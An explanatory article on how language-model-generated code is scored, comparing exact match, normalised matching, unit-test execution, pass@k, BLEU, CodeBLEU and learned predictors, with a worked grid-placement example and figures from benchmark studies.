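# Exact-match and execution-based scoring of generated code

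## Two ways to decide whether generated code is correct

Exact-match scoring grades a program written by a language model by comparing its text with that of a correct program. Execution-based scoring runs the generated program and checks its output or the state it leaves behind. The two methods often disagree because there are usually many ways to write a program that does a given job. *Towards No-Code Programming of Cobots* (Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2024) tested models on writing code that places parts on a grid. In one condition, the exact-match score was 0, but every program produced the correct board.

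Scores of this kind usually come from a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. For each task, the model receives a prompt that describes the job, often with some surrounding code or a few worked examples. Each task also has a reference solution, which is a program, query or final state accepted as correct. A scorer can check whether the generated program resembles the reference or whether it does the job described in the prompt. The first check needs only the two texts, while the second needs a working environment, inputs to run the program on, and a record of the right results.

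### A small example

Take a grid of eight rows and eight columns on which a robot stacks parts. The instruction is to place a red nut in the fifth row, third column, and then a yellow washer on top of it. The model may use one ready-made function, `put(board, shape, color, x, y)`, where `x` is the row and `y` the column. Both count from 0, so the fifth row and third column become 4 and 2. A second call on the same cell stacks the new part on the old one. The reference solution is:

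```
put(board, 'nut', 'red', 4, 2)
put(board, 'washer', 'yellow', 4, 2)
```

Suppose that a model answers the same prompt five times. Candidate A is identical to the reference. The other four are:

```
# B
put(board,"nut","red",4,2)
put(board,"washer","yellow",4,2)

# C
for shape, color in [('nut', 'red'), ('washer', 'yellow')]:
    put(board, shape, color, 4, 2)

# D
put(board, 'nut', 'yellow', 4, 2)
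put(board, 'washer', 'red', 4, 2)

# E
put(board, 'nut', 'red', 4, 2)
```

(The lines that begin with # are labels and do not belong to the programs.)

| Candidate | Difference from the reference | Same text? | Builds the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | yes | yes |
| B | spacing and quotation marks | no | yes |
| C | a loop in place of two separate calls | no | yes |
| D | the two colours swapped | no | no |
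| E | no washer | no | no |

The example is constructed, based on an appendix in which Kranti and colleagues compare five generated programs with a reference for the same target. Three of their programs rebuild the target, one swaps the colours, and one leaves a red screw in the cell. In place of that last program, the example here uses candidate E, which leaves out the washer.

A character-by-character comparison accepts only candidate A, for a score of 1 in 5. Running the code and inspecting the board gives 3 in 5. How different a program looks from the reference is a poor guide to whether it works. Candidate D only swaps two words of the reference, but it builds the wrong thing. The loop in candidate C gives the correct result even though it looks quite unlike the reference.

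Whether a candidate passes also depends on what the scorer checks after the run. In Kranti and colleagues' simulator, two parts of the same type or colour cannot sit on each other, and nothing can sit on a screw. Candidates D and E break none of these rules, so both finish without an error. The scorer can detect that they are wrong only by comparing the finished board with the target board.

### Functional equivalence and unit tests

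Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same result on every permitted input. Candidates B and C are functionally equivalent to the reference, and one run is enough to show this because the only permitted input is an empty board.

Most programs accept far more inputs than anyone can try. One task in HumanEval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2021, asks for a function `incr_list` that adds 1 to every number in a list, which can have any length and hold any numbers. Scorers therefore use unit tests to check a sample of inputs. A unit test runs one small piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, `incr_list([1, 2, 3])` must return `[2, 3, 4]`.

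A program usually has to pass all the tests for its task to count as correct. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) therefore defines correctness relative to a set of tests, and a program is correct with respect to that set if it passes every test in it. A function that ignores its input and always returns `[2, 3, 4]` is correct with respect to the single test above, but a second test with a different list would catch the error.

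Exact match typically errs by rejecting a correct program, which is a false failure. Two programs with identical text behave identically in the same environment, so a match is strong evidence of correctness, but a mismatch is hardly evidence of an error, as candidates B and C show. A thin test set typically errs by accepting a wrong program, which is a false pass. If a program gives a wrong answer on even one permitted input, it is certainly not equivalent to the reference, provided that the test is sound. Passing every test only shows that the program is right on the inputs tested.

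### From matching to testing

The practice of scoring code by matching it against a reference came from machine translation. In 2002 Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences between a machine's translation and a reference translation. A translation can't be run to see whether it works, so comparing it with a good one was a sensible substitute. Researchers who then applied translation methods to programming languages kept BLEU, even though programs can be run. *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (2021) traces BLEU through code-translation studies from 2013 to 2017, and exact match to a 2018 study.

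Researchers relied on matching partly out of habit, but also because many tasks had no tests to run. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) compared five earlier datasets that paired written descriptions with code. Four had no test cases, including one with more than two million Java programs. The paper argued that work on such data inevitably fell back on exact match, BLEU and similar substitutes. Its own dataset has 18,356 C++ programs from a programming-contest site, with an average of 38.6 test cases per program. Paid annotators described each program line by line. A system could use some of the tests while searching for a program, but its final answer counted only if it also passed a hidden set. The paper gave the example of `if (b)` and `if (b == true)`, which do the same thing when `b` is a Boolean variable, although exact match rejects one when the reference is the other.

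A year later, Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) presented TransCoder, a model that translates functions between C++, Java and Python, in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*. They introduced a score called computational accuracy, which counts a translated function as correct if it returns the same outputs as the reference function on the unit test inputs. The reference's outputs still define the right answers, but its wording no longer matters. They also reported the exact-match rate and BLEU, and a large share of the translations that passed the tests did not match the reference.

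OpenAI's paper on Codex, a model trained on public Python code, brought testing into the mainstream. In that paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) observed that researchers still graded code models mostly by matching. They objected that comparison with a single reference cannot account for the large and complex space of programs equivalent to it. They also noted that human developers seldom write all their tests before the code, but new code usually has to pass tests before it can be added to a project.

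That paper introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems. Each has the opening line of a Python function, a description of what the function should do, and unit tests, 7.7 on average. The team wrote the problems by hand because the model's training data covered a large fraction of GitHub, the main public store of code, which already contained solutions to many published problems.

### pass@k

A language model usually generates a different program each time it receives the same prompt, so a single attempt per task is a noisy measure. The standard solution is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues credit the idea to Kulal and colleagues, whose own score, "success rate at B", counts the problems that a search solves within B attempts to compile and run a program.

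The obvious way to measure pass@k is to generate k programs per task and see whether any of them passes. Chen and colleagues found that the result can vary a good deal from one run to the next. They generated more programs than they needed, n = 200 per task, counted the number c that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain nothing but failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

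In the example of the five board programs, n = 5 and c = 3. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. For k = 2, only one of the ten possible pairs, D with E, contains no correct program, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. For k = 3, the score is 1, because only two programs are wrong and any three must include a correct one.

Chen and colleagues show that a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is biased. On the same five programs it gives 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for k = 2, which is too low because the formula allows the same wrong program to be drawn twice in one pair. The size of the error depends on how far n exceeds k. With 200 programs, 120 of them correct, and k = 2, the simpler formula gives 0.840 instead of 0.841. With ten programs, one of them correct, and k = 10, it gives 0.65 instead of 1. *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) gives an equivalent of the simpler formula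 as its definition of pass@k. When comparing pass@k figures from different papers, it therefore helps to check n as well as k.

What pass@k measures depends on k. A version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one program per problem. With 100 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. The higher figure applies to a user who already has the tests and can use them to pick out a working program. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the program to which the model had given the highest average probability, without using the tests, the figure was 44.5%. Scores also depend on temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since variety helps when only one program has to be correct.

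### Which scores researchers use now

Testing has become the norm. Two surveys reflect this: *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls pass@k the de facto standard for code-generation benchmarks, and *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) describes BLEU and its variant for code, CodeBLEU, as "increasingly marginalized". Some researchers report both kinds of score but give one priority. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) uses pass@k as the main measure of correctness and reports similarity to the reference as extra information, because similarity can vary even among programs that all work.

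pass@k has limits of its own. It needs a yes-or-no notion of correctness, as *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out, and so it does not suit a task such as writing comments for existing code, where many different answers are acceptable. It also gives no information about how near a failed attempt came, an objection that *PROBE* (2026) raises against execution-based scores in general. Candidate E, with one of the two parts in the right place, counts for exactly as much as an empty program.

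Matching remains in use. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark for software on embedded devices such as vehicle and industrial controllers, uses tests for one of its three groups of tasks, translating code from one operating system to another. The translated program must compile, run and pass every test. The benchmark uses CodeBLEU to score writing functions and filling in missing blocks of code, and exact match to score very short completions. A model's translation score therefore measures how its code behaves, while its code-writing score measures how closely the code resembles what the original developers wrote.

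## How exact match is computed and why it can be zero

An exact-match score is the share of tasks on which the generated program is identical to the reference. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, write it for N tasks as

EM = (1/N) × Σ I(generated program = reference program)

where I is 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they are not. Their survey covers text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Much of the work on exact match comes from that field.

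The formula doesn't define "equal". Dave and colleagues compare the queries as written. *ROSE* (2026), a paper on scoring the same task, uses "exact match" to mean comparing queries after they have been normalised, or rewritten into a standard form. Two papers can therefore report different exact-match scores for the same outputs.

### Levels of comparison

A scorer can loosen the comparison in steps. The table shows how the five board programs, A to E, score at six levels of strictness. Programs A, B and C build the right board. Each level also allows the differences that the levels above it allow.

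| Level | What it newly forgives | Accepts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw string | nothing | A | 1 in 5 |
| Whitespace and quotation marks | spacing, single or double quotes | A, B | 2 in 5 |
| Tokens | comments, line breaks inside brackets | A, B | 2 in 5 |
| Syntax tree | redundant brackets | A, B | 2 in 5 |
| Renamed variables | the programmer's choice of names | A, B | 2 in 5 |
| Domain rules | here, a loop over a fixed list | A, B, C | 3 in 5 |

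A raw string comparison rejects even a copy of the reference with an extra blank line at the end. The next level standardises spaces and quotation marks, which is enough to accept candidate B. However, simple find-and-replace rules can erase differences that affect what the code does. In Python, unindenting a line under an `if` makes it run whether or not the condition holds, but a scorer that deletes every space treats the two programs as identical.

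Comparing tokens avoids this problem. A tokeniser splits a program into its smallest meaningful units, such as names, numbers, brackets and quoted text. Python's tokeniser records indentation and keeps the spaces inside quoted text, so `'hex nut'` and `'hexnut'` stay different. It also keeps the quotation marks, so candidate B passes the token comparison only because the scorer has already made the marks uniform.

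A parser turns the tokens into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of the program fit together. The reference's tree has two calls to `put` side by side. Candidate B has the same tree, since the tree doesn't record spacing or quotation marks. Candidate C's tree has a loop with one call inside, so it still doesn't match.

Renaming variables in order of appearance, to `v1`, `v2` and so on, doesn't help candidate C either, because the reference has no loop. Renaming would let C match another loop that uses `s` and `c` instead of `shape` and `color`. The scorer must leave names like `put` unchanged, because they refer to something outside the program.

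Candidate C can match the reference only under a rule that uses more information about the language or the task. One such rule replaces a loop over a fixed list with the separate calls it makes, which turns C into the reference. In SQL, a common rule ignores the order of conditions joined by AND. Dave and colleagues give the example of two queries for active employees in sales that list the department and activity conditions in opposite orders. The queries return the same rows, but plain exact match gives the second a 0 when the first is the reference.

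A rule that is safe in one language can be wrong in another. Python evaluates `x != 0 and 10 / x > 1` from left to right and stops at the first false condition, so swapping the conditions would make the program crash when `x` is 0. In the board task, sorting the `put` calls would also be wrong, because it would equate a washer on a nut with a nut on a washer. Comparing the sets of shapes and colours separately would accept candidate D, which has the right shapes and colours but in the wrong pairs.

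### Exact set match in Spider

Many text-to-SQL papers use a looser comparison from *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark of 10,181 questions about 200 databases. The scorer splits both queries into clauses, such as SELECT, which names the columns to return, and WHERE, which sets conditions on the rows. It then compares each clause as a set of parts, so their order doesn't matter. A query scores 1 only if every clause matches.

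Exact set match also ignores constants, so a query for people over 30 matches a query for people over 40. Yu and colleagues left constants out because the models of the time did badly even on query structure. The best one scored 12.4% on databases it had not seen in training.

The published scoring script is looser than this description. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) found that it accidentally ignored the conditions for joining two tables. A query that links dogs to breeds by the wrong column can therefore pass, as an example in *ETM* (Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi, 2024) shows. *ETM* also found that the script does not distinguish returning one row from returning two, and that it often ignores DISTINCT, the keyword that removes duplicate rows. According to *SPARQLing Database Queries from Intermediate Question Decompositions* (2021),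 even incomplete queries that cannot run sometimes get high scores.

The same script rejects many correct queries. A query can list the templates that no document uses by subtracting one list from another with EXCEPT or by filtering the first list with NOT IN. It can find the latest date in a table by taking the maximum or by sorting the dates from newest to oldest and taking the first. Zhong and colleagues found that exact set match rejects one version when the other is the reference.

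The study measured how often exact set match rejects correct queries by running the queries of 21 systems on many specially generated databases. With the join error repaired, the metric wrongly rejected 2.6% of queries on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. On the benchmark's "hard" questions, the highest rate for any system was 12.1%.

The false-failure rate is higher for language models that receive only a prompt. Ascoli and colleagues tested nine models and found rates of up to 28.9%. They point out that prompted models vary more in style than models with extra training on the task. Yu and colleagues probably added to the gap by telling their annotators to choose the same query pattern whenever several equivalent ones were possible. A model trained on Spider's examples can learn these conventions, but a prompted model may never have seen them.

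Exact set match is still used. *Reliable Text-to-SQL in Resource-Constrained Settings* (2026) reports it alongside execution accuracy, the share of queries that return the right result, but describes execution accuracy as usually the more faithful measure.

### Canonical match in OptiSQL

A more cautious approach is to allow only rewrites that should never change what a query does. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OptiSQL*, use one for a model that writes SQL from pictures of tables. Their canonical match puts both queries through the same steps:

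1. Remove comments and standardise special characters (optional).
2. Write all keywords in the same case.
3. Standardise the spaces, including those around operators such as `=`.
4. Remove brackets that have no effect.
5. Parse the query, find each unbroken chain of AND conditions or OR conditions in a WHERE clause, and sort the chain alphabetically.
6. Turn the result back into text and compare the two strings.

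Suppose the reference ends in `WHERE dept = 'Sales' AND active = 1` and the model writes `where (active=1) and dept='Sales'`. Both become `where active = 1 and dept = 'Sales'`, so the queries match. Unlike exact set match, the comparison keeps the constants, so a query about the wrong department fails.

Li and colleagues do not reorder joins, rearrange nested conditions or rewrite subqueries, because such changes can alter the result or require knowledge of the database. Canonical match therefore still rejects a query that uses NOT IN when the reference uses EXCEPT.

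Ascoli and colleagues go further by using that knowledge. Their score compares syntax trees after applying a list of equivalence rules, many of which hold only under stated conditions. Counting the rows of a table gives the same result as counting the entries in one column if the column has no empty entries. EXCEPT and NOT IN are interchangeable if the column has no duplicates and no empty entries. Taking the maximum is the same as sorting and taking the first row, but only if the table is not empty. The scorer can look up some of these facts in the database's schema, the description of its tables and columns. With these rules, the highest false-failure rate fell from 28.9% to 2.7%.

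Zhong and colleagues note that a correct exact match implies that two queries are equivalent, and therefore that they return the same result on any test database. If a normaliser never changes what a query does, the exact-match score should therefore never be higher than the execution accuracy of the same outputs. In every comparison OptiSQL publishes, it is higher. The main model, for example, has a canonical match of 0.76 and an execution accuracy of 0.66. One of the two calculations or the reporting must be wrong, so OptiSQL's normalisation rules are a better guide to its method than its scores.

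### Why no normaliser catches everything

Adding more normalisation rules can't make exact match agree with functional equivalence in every case. A perfect normaliser would give two programs the same standard form exactly when they are functionally equivalent. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P, discards its output and returns 0. If P eventually stops, this second program is equivalent to one that just returns 0; otherwise, it isn't. Comparing their standard forms would therefore show whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program.

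The same limit applies to SQL. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bound to be Complete* that no program that tries to establish whether two queries are equivalent (a verifier) can be both sound and complete. A sound verifier is always right when it declares two queries equivalent, but it misses some equivalent pairs. A complete verifier is always right when it declares two queries different, because it produces a database on which their results differ.

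A careful normaliser is like a sound verifier. One database is enough to show that two queries differ, as *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) points out. Verifiers usually look for such a database among small tables, and *SpotIt* (2025) uses this kind of limited search to check text-to-SQL scores.

The limit applies to whole programming languages and may not apply to narrow tasks. The board programs have only one permitted input, so the finished board is a perfect standard form. But the scorer has to run the program to get the board, which makes the scoring execution-based.

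### Two factors behind the score

Suppose that every reference is correct and that the normaliser never equates two programs that behave differently. Every match is then a correct program, and

EM = (share of programs that are correct) × (share of correct programs worded like the reference)

For the five board programs, a raw string comparison gives 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5. Standardising spaces and quotation marks raises only the second factor, so the score becomes 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5. The first factor measures the model's skill at the task, while the second depends on the model's style, the style of whoever wrote the references, and the normaliser.

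A correct program cannot match a wrong reference, and references are often wrong. Dave and colleagues cite expert audits that found errors in more than half of the examined tasks in two text-to-SQL benchmarks, BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow.

A simple model shows how small the second factor can become. Suppose a program involves m choices of wording that don't affect what it does, such as whether to use a loop, what to call a variable or which of two calls to write first. If each choice in a correct program matches the reference with probability q, independently of the others, all of them match with probability q^m. The last column of the table gives the probability that a model has an exact-match score of 0 when all 130 of its programs are correct.

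| q | m | q^m | Chance of no match in 130 correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.107 | less than 1 in a million |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.0115 | 22% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0.0008 | 90% |

Even a model that matches the reference on four out of five choices will almost never reproduce a long program. Longer programs usually involve more choices, so exact match tends to fall with length even if the model makes no more mistakes. Normalisation raises the score by removing some of these choices. If it removes 10 of the 20 choices in the second row, the expected score rises from 1.15% to 10.7%.

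A single habit shared by all the outputs can reduce the score to 0. Suppose every reference puts its `put` calls inside a function, while the model always writes them without one. The probability of agreement on that choice is 0, so the whole product is 0. The score is then 0 whether or not the programs work, and a larger test set won't change it. Such a habit could explain the zero in the board experiments, where every program worked.

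In *Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 195 program translations by GPT-3.5 that had failed their unit tests. In 21 of them, all from C++ to Java, the only fault was that the model had added import lines or wrapped the function in a class, which a simple text-processing rule could undo. Such additions can therefore lower an execution-based score as well as an exact-match score.

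The independence assumption in q^m is unrealistic. A model that uses double quotation marks in one line will probably use them in the next, so twenty pairs of quotation marks amount to one choice. If all twenty choices depend on one habit that agrees with the reference 80% of the time, the chance of a full match is 0.8 instead of 0.0115. The formula shows how small differences can add up to a score near 0, but it can't be used to predict a particular model's score.

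### All-or-nothing scores and small errors

A language model writes its answer in tokens, here meaning words or pieces of words. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of L tokens is completely right with probability of about p^L. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this arithmetic in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow.

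If each token is correct with independent probability p, a 50-token answer has an expected exact-match score of 0.5% at p = 0.9 and 60.5% at p = 0.99. A steady improvement in per-token accuracy therefore looks like a sudden jump from failure to success. A score that counts wrong tokens would fall steadily over the same range, from 5 to 0.5 on average.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models in the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For longer answers, the share that were fully correct jumped at the largest model sizes. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed changing, scores improved much more gradually. They also generated more test questions and found that the smaller models, which had seemed to score 0, were right more often than chance. With 100 questions, the lowest score above 0 is 1%, so a model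 with a true accuracy of 0.1% will usually score 0.

In generated code, a token that differs from the reference isn't necessarily a mistake. Real errors and harmless differences in wording both lower the exact-match score, and their effects multiply, so the score alone can't separate them.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not really independent. A model reads its own earlier output as it writes, so one wrong turn can lead to a series of related errors. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that about 5% to 10% of tokens carry most of the risk, while the rest follow almost automatically from the context. They replace the single error rate with two:

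P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here n is the number of tokens, k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. If k grows more slowly than n, long answers fail much less often than p^L predicts. The model draws on evidence from earlier studies, but nobody has measured all its quantities on one benchmark. It also describes errors of substance, whereas exact match penalises every departure from the reference, so an error in a predictable token such as a quotation mark can lower the score as much as a wrong number.

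Researchers still disagree about how many sudden leaps come from the choice of score. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) review later studies in which some leaps remained under graded scores, and they question whether counting wrong tokens is a good measure of arithmetic. Even so, all-or-nothing scoring can hide real differences between models whose exact-match scores are at or near zero.

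### Investigating a zero

Before concluding that a model can't do a task, a scorer can look for the cause of a zero in five steps.

1. Read ten outputs, chosen at random, next to their references. If all ten differ from the reference in the same way, then at least 74% of all the outputs probably do too (a one-sided 95% bound).
2. Feed the references into the scorer in place of the model's outputs. The score must be 100%. A lower figure means that the scorer is at fault, perhaps because it normalises only one of the two programs or pairs outputs with the wrong tasks.
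3. Check the extraction. The harness, the software that extracts, runs and checks the code, has to separate the program from the rest of the model's response. Explanations, formatting marks, added import lines or an answer cut off at the length limit can make every comparison fail.
4. Loosen the comparison one level at a time and record the score at each level. A large jump at one level suggests a shared habit, while a slow rise over several levels suggests many separate differences. Include some programs that are known to be wrong, like candidates D and E, to see whether a level has become too loose.
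5. Run the code. If most programs work, the zero comes from their wording. If none of them work, read the error messages before blaming the model, since a missing import or an unexpected class can make correct logic fail every test.

Even a zero that passes these checks has a margin of error. If the true match rate is r, the chance of seeing no match in 130 independent tasks is (1 − r)^130. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 2.3%, which is therefore the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate. For any reasonably large test set with no matches, dividing 3 by the number of tasks closely approximates this bound. With 1,000 tasks, it is about 0.3%.

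The bound limits only the match rate, so the share of correct programs could still be anything from 0 to 100%. The bound also shows why two models that both score 0 cannot be ranked. One may match the reference on 2% of tasks and the other on none, yet both could score 0 on a test of 130 tasks.

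## Similarity scores and other judgements made without running the code

A graded score can separate two models that both score 0 on exact match, because it gives partial credit for code that is close to the reference. Most graded scores measure how similar the code's text or structure is to the reference's. Newer ones use a trained model to estimate whether the program would work. None of these scores require running the code.

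### BLEU and edit similarity

BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each n from 1 to 4, the scorer calculates the precision pₙ, the share of the generated program's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a matching token doesn't help. The score combines the four precisions with a brevity penalty, BP:

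BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Without the brevity penalty (BP), a program consisting of one line copied from a long reference would get a perfect score. BP is 1 if the generated program is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c that of the generated program.

The table shows this calculation for three of the board programs. A quoted word counts as one token, and line breaks and indentation don't count, so the reference has 24 tokens.

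| Candidate | Tokens | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU | Builds the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (loop) | 31 | 20/31 | 11/30 | 7/29 | 3/28 | 1 | 0.28 | yes |
| D (colours swapped) | 24 | 24/24 | 23/23 | 20/22 | 17/21 | 1 | 0.93 | no |
| E (no washer) | 12 | 12/12 | 11/11 | 10/10 | 9/9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | no |

Candidate D has the same 24 tokens as the reference and the same 23 pairs of adjacent tokens, since each colour still stands between two commas. The swap changes only two runs of three tokens and four runs of four. Candidate C, the correct loop, adds loop keywords, brackets and variable names, so few of its longer runs match. It therefore scores far below D, which has the wrong colours, and also below candidate E, which builds half the target and loses nearly two-thirds of its score to the brevity penalty.

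*CodeScore* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with a sorting function. A copy of the reference with `=` in place of `>` can't run, but it gets a BLEU score of 0.961. A correct version with different names and an early exit gets 0.204.

Edit similarity is based on the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The scorer divides this number by a length and subtracts the result from 1. If the length is the reference's 24 tokens, Candidate D, which needs two replacements, scores 0.92, and Candidate C, which needs 15 edits, scores 0.38. Dividing by the length of the longer of the two programs instead would raise C's score to 0.52. Many tools also count characters rather than tokens, so a published score is hard to interpret unless the length and unit are stated.

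### CodeBLEU

BLEU treats a program as a flat string of words. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, proposed a weighted sum that also takes account of a program's structure:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df

- BLEU is the ordinary score.
- BLEU_weight compares single tokens only and gives keywords of the language, such as `return`, five times the weight of other tokens.
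- Match_ast is the share of the reference's sub-trees that also occur in the generated program's syntax tree. The scorer first removes the leaves of both trees, which hold the names and values.
- Match_df is the share of the reference's data-flow items that the generated program also has. Each item records which variable another variable's value comes from. The scorer standardises variable names first.

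Ren and colleagues added the data-flow part to catch errors such as returning `x` instead of `y`. In their example of that error, out of 100, BLEU is 95.47 and the tree match is 100.

One worked example in the CodeBLEU paper is a Java function that has a wrong type, an undeclared variable and a missing closing bracket, and can't compile. It scores 75.43 on BLEU, 74.91 on weighted n-gram match, 61.90 on syntax-tree match (13 of 21 sub-trees) and 66.67 on data-flow match (2 of 3 items). With equal weights, its CodeBLEU score is 69.73. A correct program that differs from the reference only in a variable's name scores 88.04.

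Ren and colleagues recommend weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which would change these two scores to 66.5 and 95.2 and widen the gap between the broken program and the correct one from 18 points to 29. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) includes those weights in the definition, whereas Dong and colleagues use 0.25 for each part and call that the usual choice.

None of the added parts can detect the error in candidate D. Without its leaves, D's tree is identical to the reference's. The colours are fixed values rather than variables, so swapping them doesn't change the data flow. Three of the four parts therefore have perfect scores, and with equal weights D's CodeBLEU is 0.98, which is higher than its BLEU.

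The original evidence for CodeBLEU came from ten programmers, who rated the output of three or four systems on each of three tasks, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). CodeBLEU's correlation with the ratings was between 0.970 and 0.979, compared with 0.923 to 0.967 for BLEU, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Each correlation was calculated from the average scores of only three or four systems. It shows that systems with better ratings also had higher CodeBLEU scores, but provides almost no evidence about whether a particular program with a high score will work.

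### Embedding scores and learned predictors

Embedding scores are meant to capture the similarity between different tokens that play similar roles. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. CodeBERTScore, which uses a model trained on code, pairs each token of the generated program with the most similar token of the reference and averages the similarities to get a precision. Pairing in the other direction gives a recall, and the final score combines the two.

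Dong and colleagues found that these scores cluster near the top of the scale. In one of their datasets, the average CodeBERTScore was 0.76, although the programs passed only 18% of their tests on average.

Their own score, CodeScore, predicts test results. They ran many generated programs on more than 100 tests per task, recorded the share of tests each program passed, and trained a model to predict that share from the program's text. The model can also use the task description, the reference solution or both. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the programs matched their ranking by tests passed. APPS-Eval consists mainly of programming-contest problems, MBPP-Eval of short Python exercises and HE-Eval of HumanEval tasks.

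| Score | APPS-Eval | MBPP-Eval | HE-Eval | Running time on APPS-Eval (BLEU = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 7.8 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 27.8 |
| CodeScore | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 44.2 |
| The benchmark's original tests | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1,500 |

CodeScore did much better than the similarity scores, even on HE-Eval, which was not in its training data. On APPS-Eval it also agreed with the full test results better than the original, smaller test sets did, though the original tests did better on the other two datasets. Only about 0.1% of the programs in the APPS-Eval test set passed every test, so the result on that dataset mostly reflects an ability to rank incorrect programs by how bad they are, not to identify correct ones.

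### How similarity relates to correctness

Chen and colleagues compared the BLEU scores of correct and wrong programs that Codex wrote for HumanEval, task by task. The scores overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often had higher BLEU than correct ones. Liu, Pinckney and colleagues (2023), in *VerilogEval*, found a similar overlap for Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The first paper plots only four tasks and the second only two, so they show that the problem exists but not how large it is overall.

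*PCEVAL* (Song, Lee and Jeon, 2026) reports average CodeBLEU scores for working and failing code. The benchmark has 50 projects for Arduino, a small circuit board used in teaching, with components such as lights, buzzers and distance sensors. Models wrote code for a given circuit five times per project, and a simulator checked whether the project worked. When the circuit was described as a list of connections, GPT-4.1's mean CodeBLEU was 0.53 for working code and 0.52 for failing code.

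Working code had a higher average CodeBLEU score than failing code for all eleven models in the comparison, by 0.01 to 0.11 on one task and by 0.02 to 0.22 when the models instead received a detailed wiring layout. CodeBLEU carries some information about correctness, but no single cut-off would work for every model, because GPT-4.1's failing programs had a higher average than the working programs of five other models. Song and colleagues suggest that small errors such as a wrong pin number may be responsible, since they stop the project from working but barely change the score.

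Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (*Beyond BLEU*, 2026) tested similarity scores on round-trip translation. They generated 1,024 random C programs and compiled them to machine-level code. A language model then translated this code into a higher-level form, which they compiled again. Each program prints a checksum, a number calculated from its intermediate results, so a changed checksum reveals an error. They also measured how similar the machine-level code was before and after the round trip.

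| Compiler setting | Score | Mean, correct | Mean, wrong | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | BLEU | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| No optimisation | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Full optimisation | BLEU | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Full optimisation | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

A version of BLEU that counts only single tokens did worst, with a correlation of −0.13 on unoptimised code. CodeBLEU had the highest correlation, 0.35, which means it accounts for about 12% of the variation in whether a translation works. Formatting alone can't explain these low correlations, because compiling removes differences in layout and most differences in naming. The comparison leaves out translations that failed to compile, some of which might have received low similarity scores.

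Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, compared many more scores while studying whether models reproduce what a function in their training data does without copying its text. An AI coding agent ran the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs, and the two functions counted as equivalent if at least 80% of the results matched. No text, structural, embedding or judge score had a correlation above 0.53 with the share of matching results.

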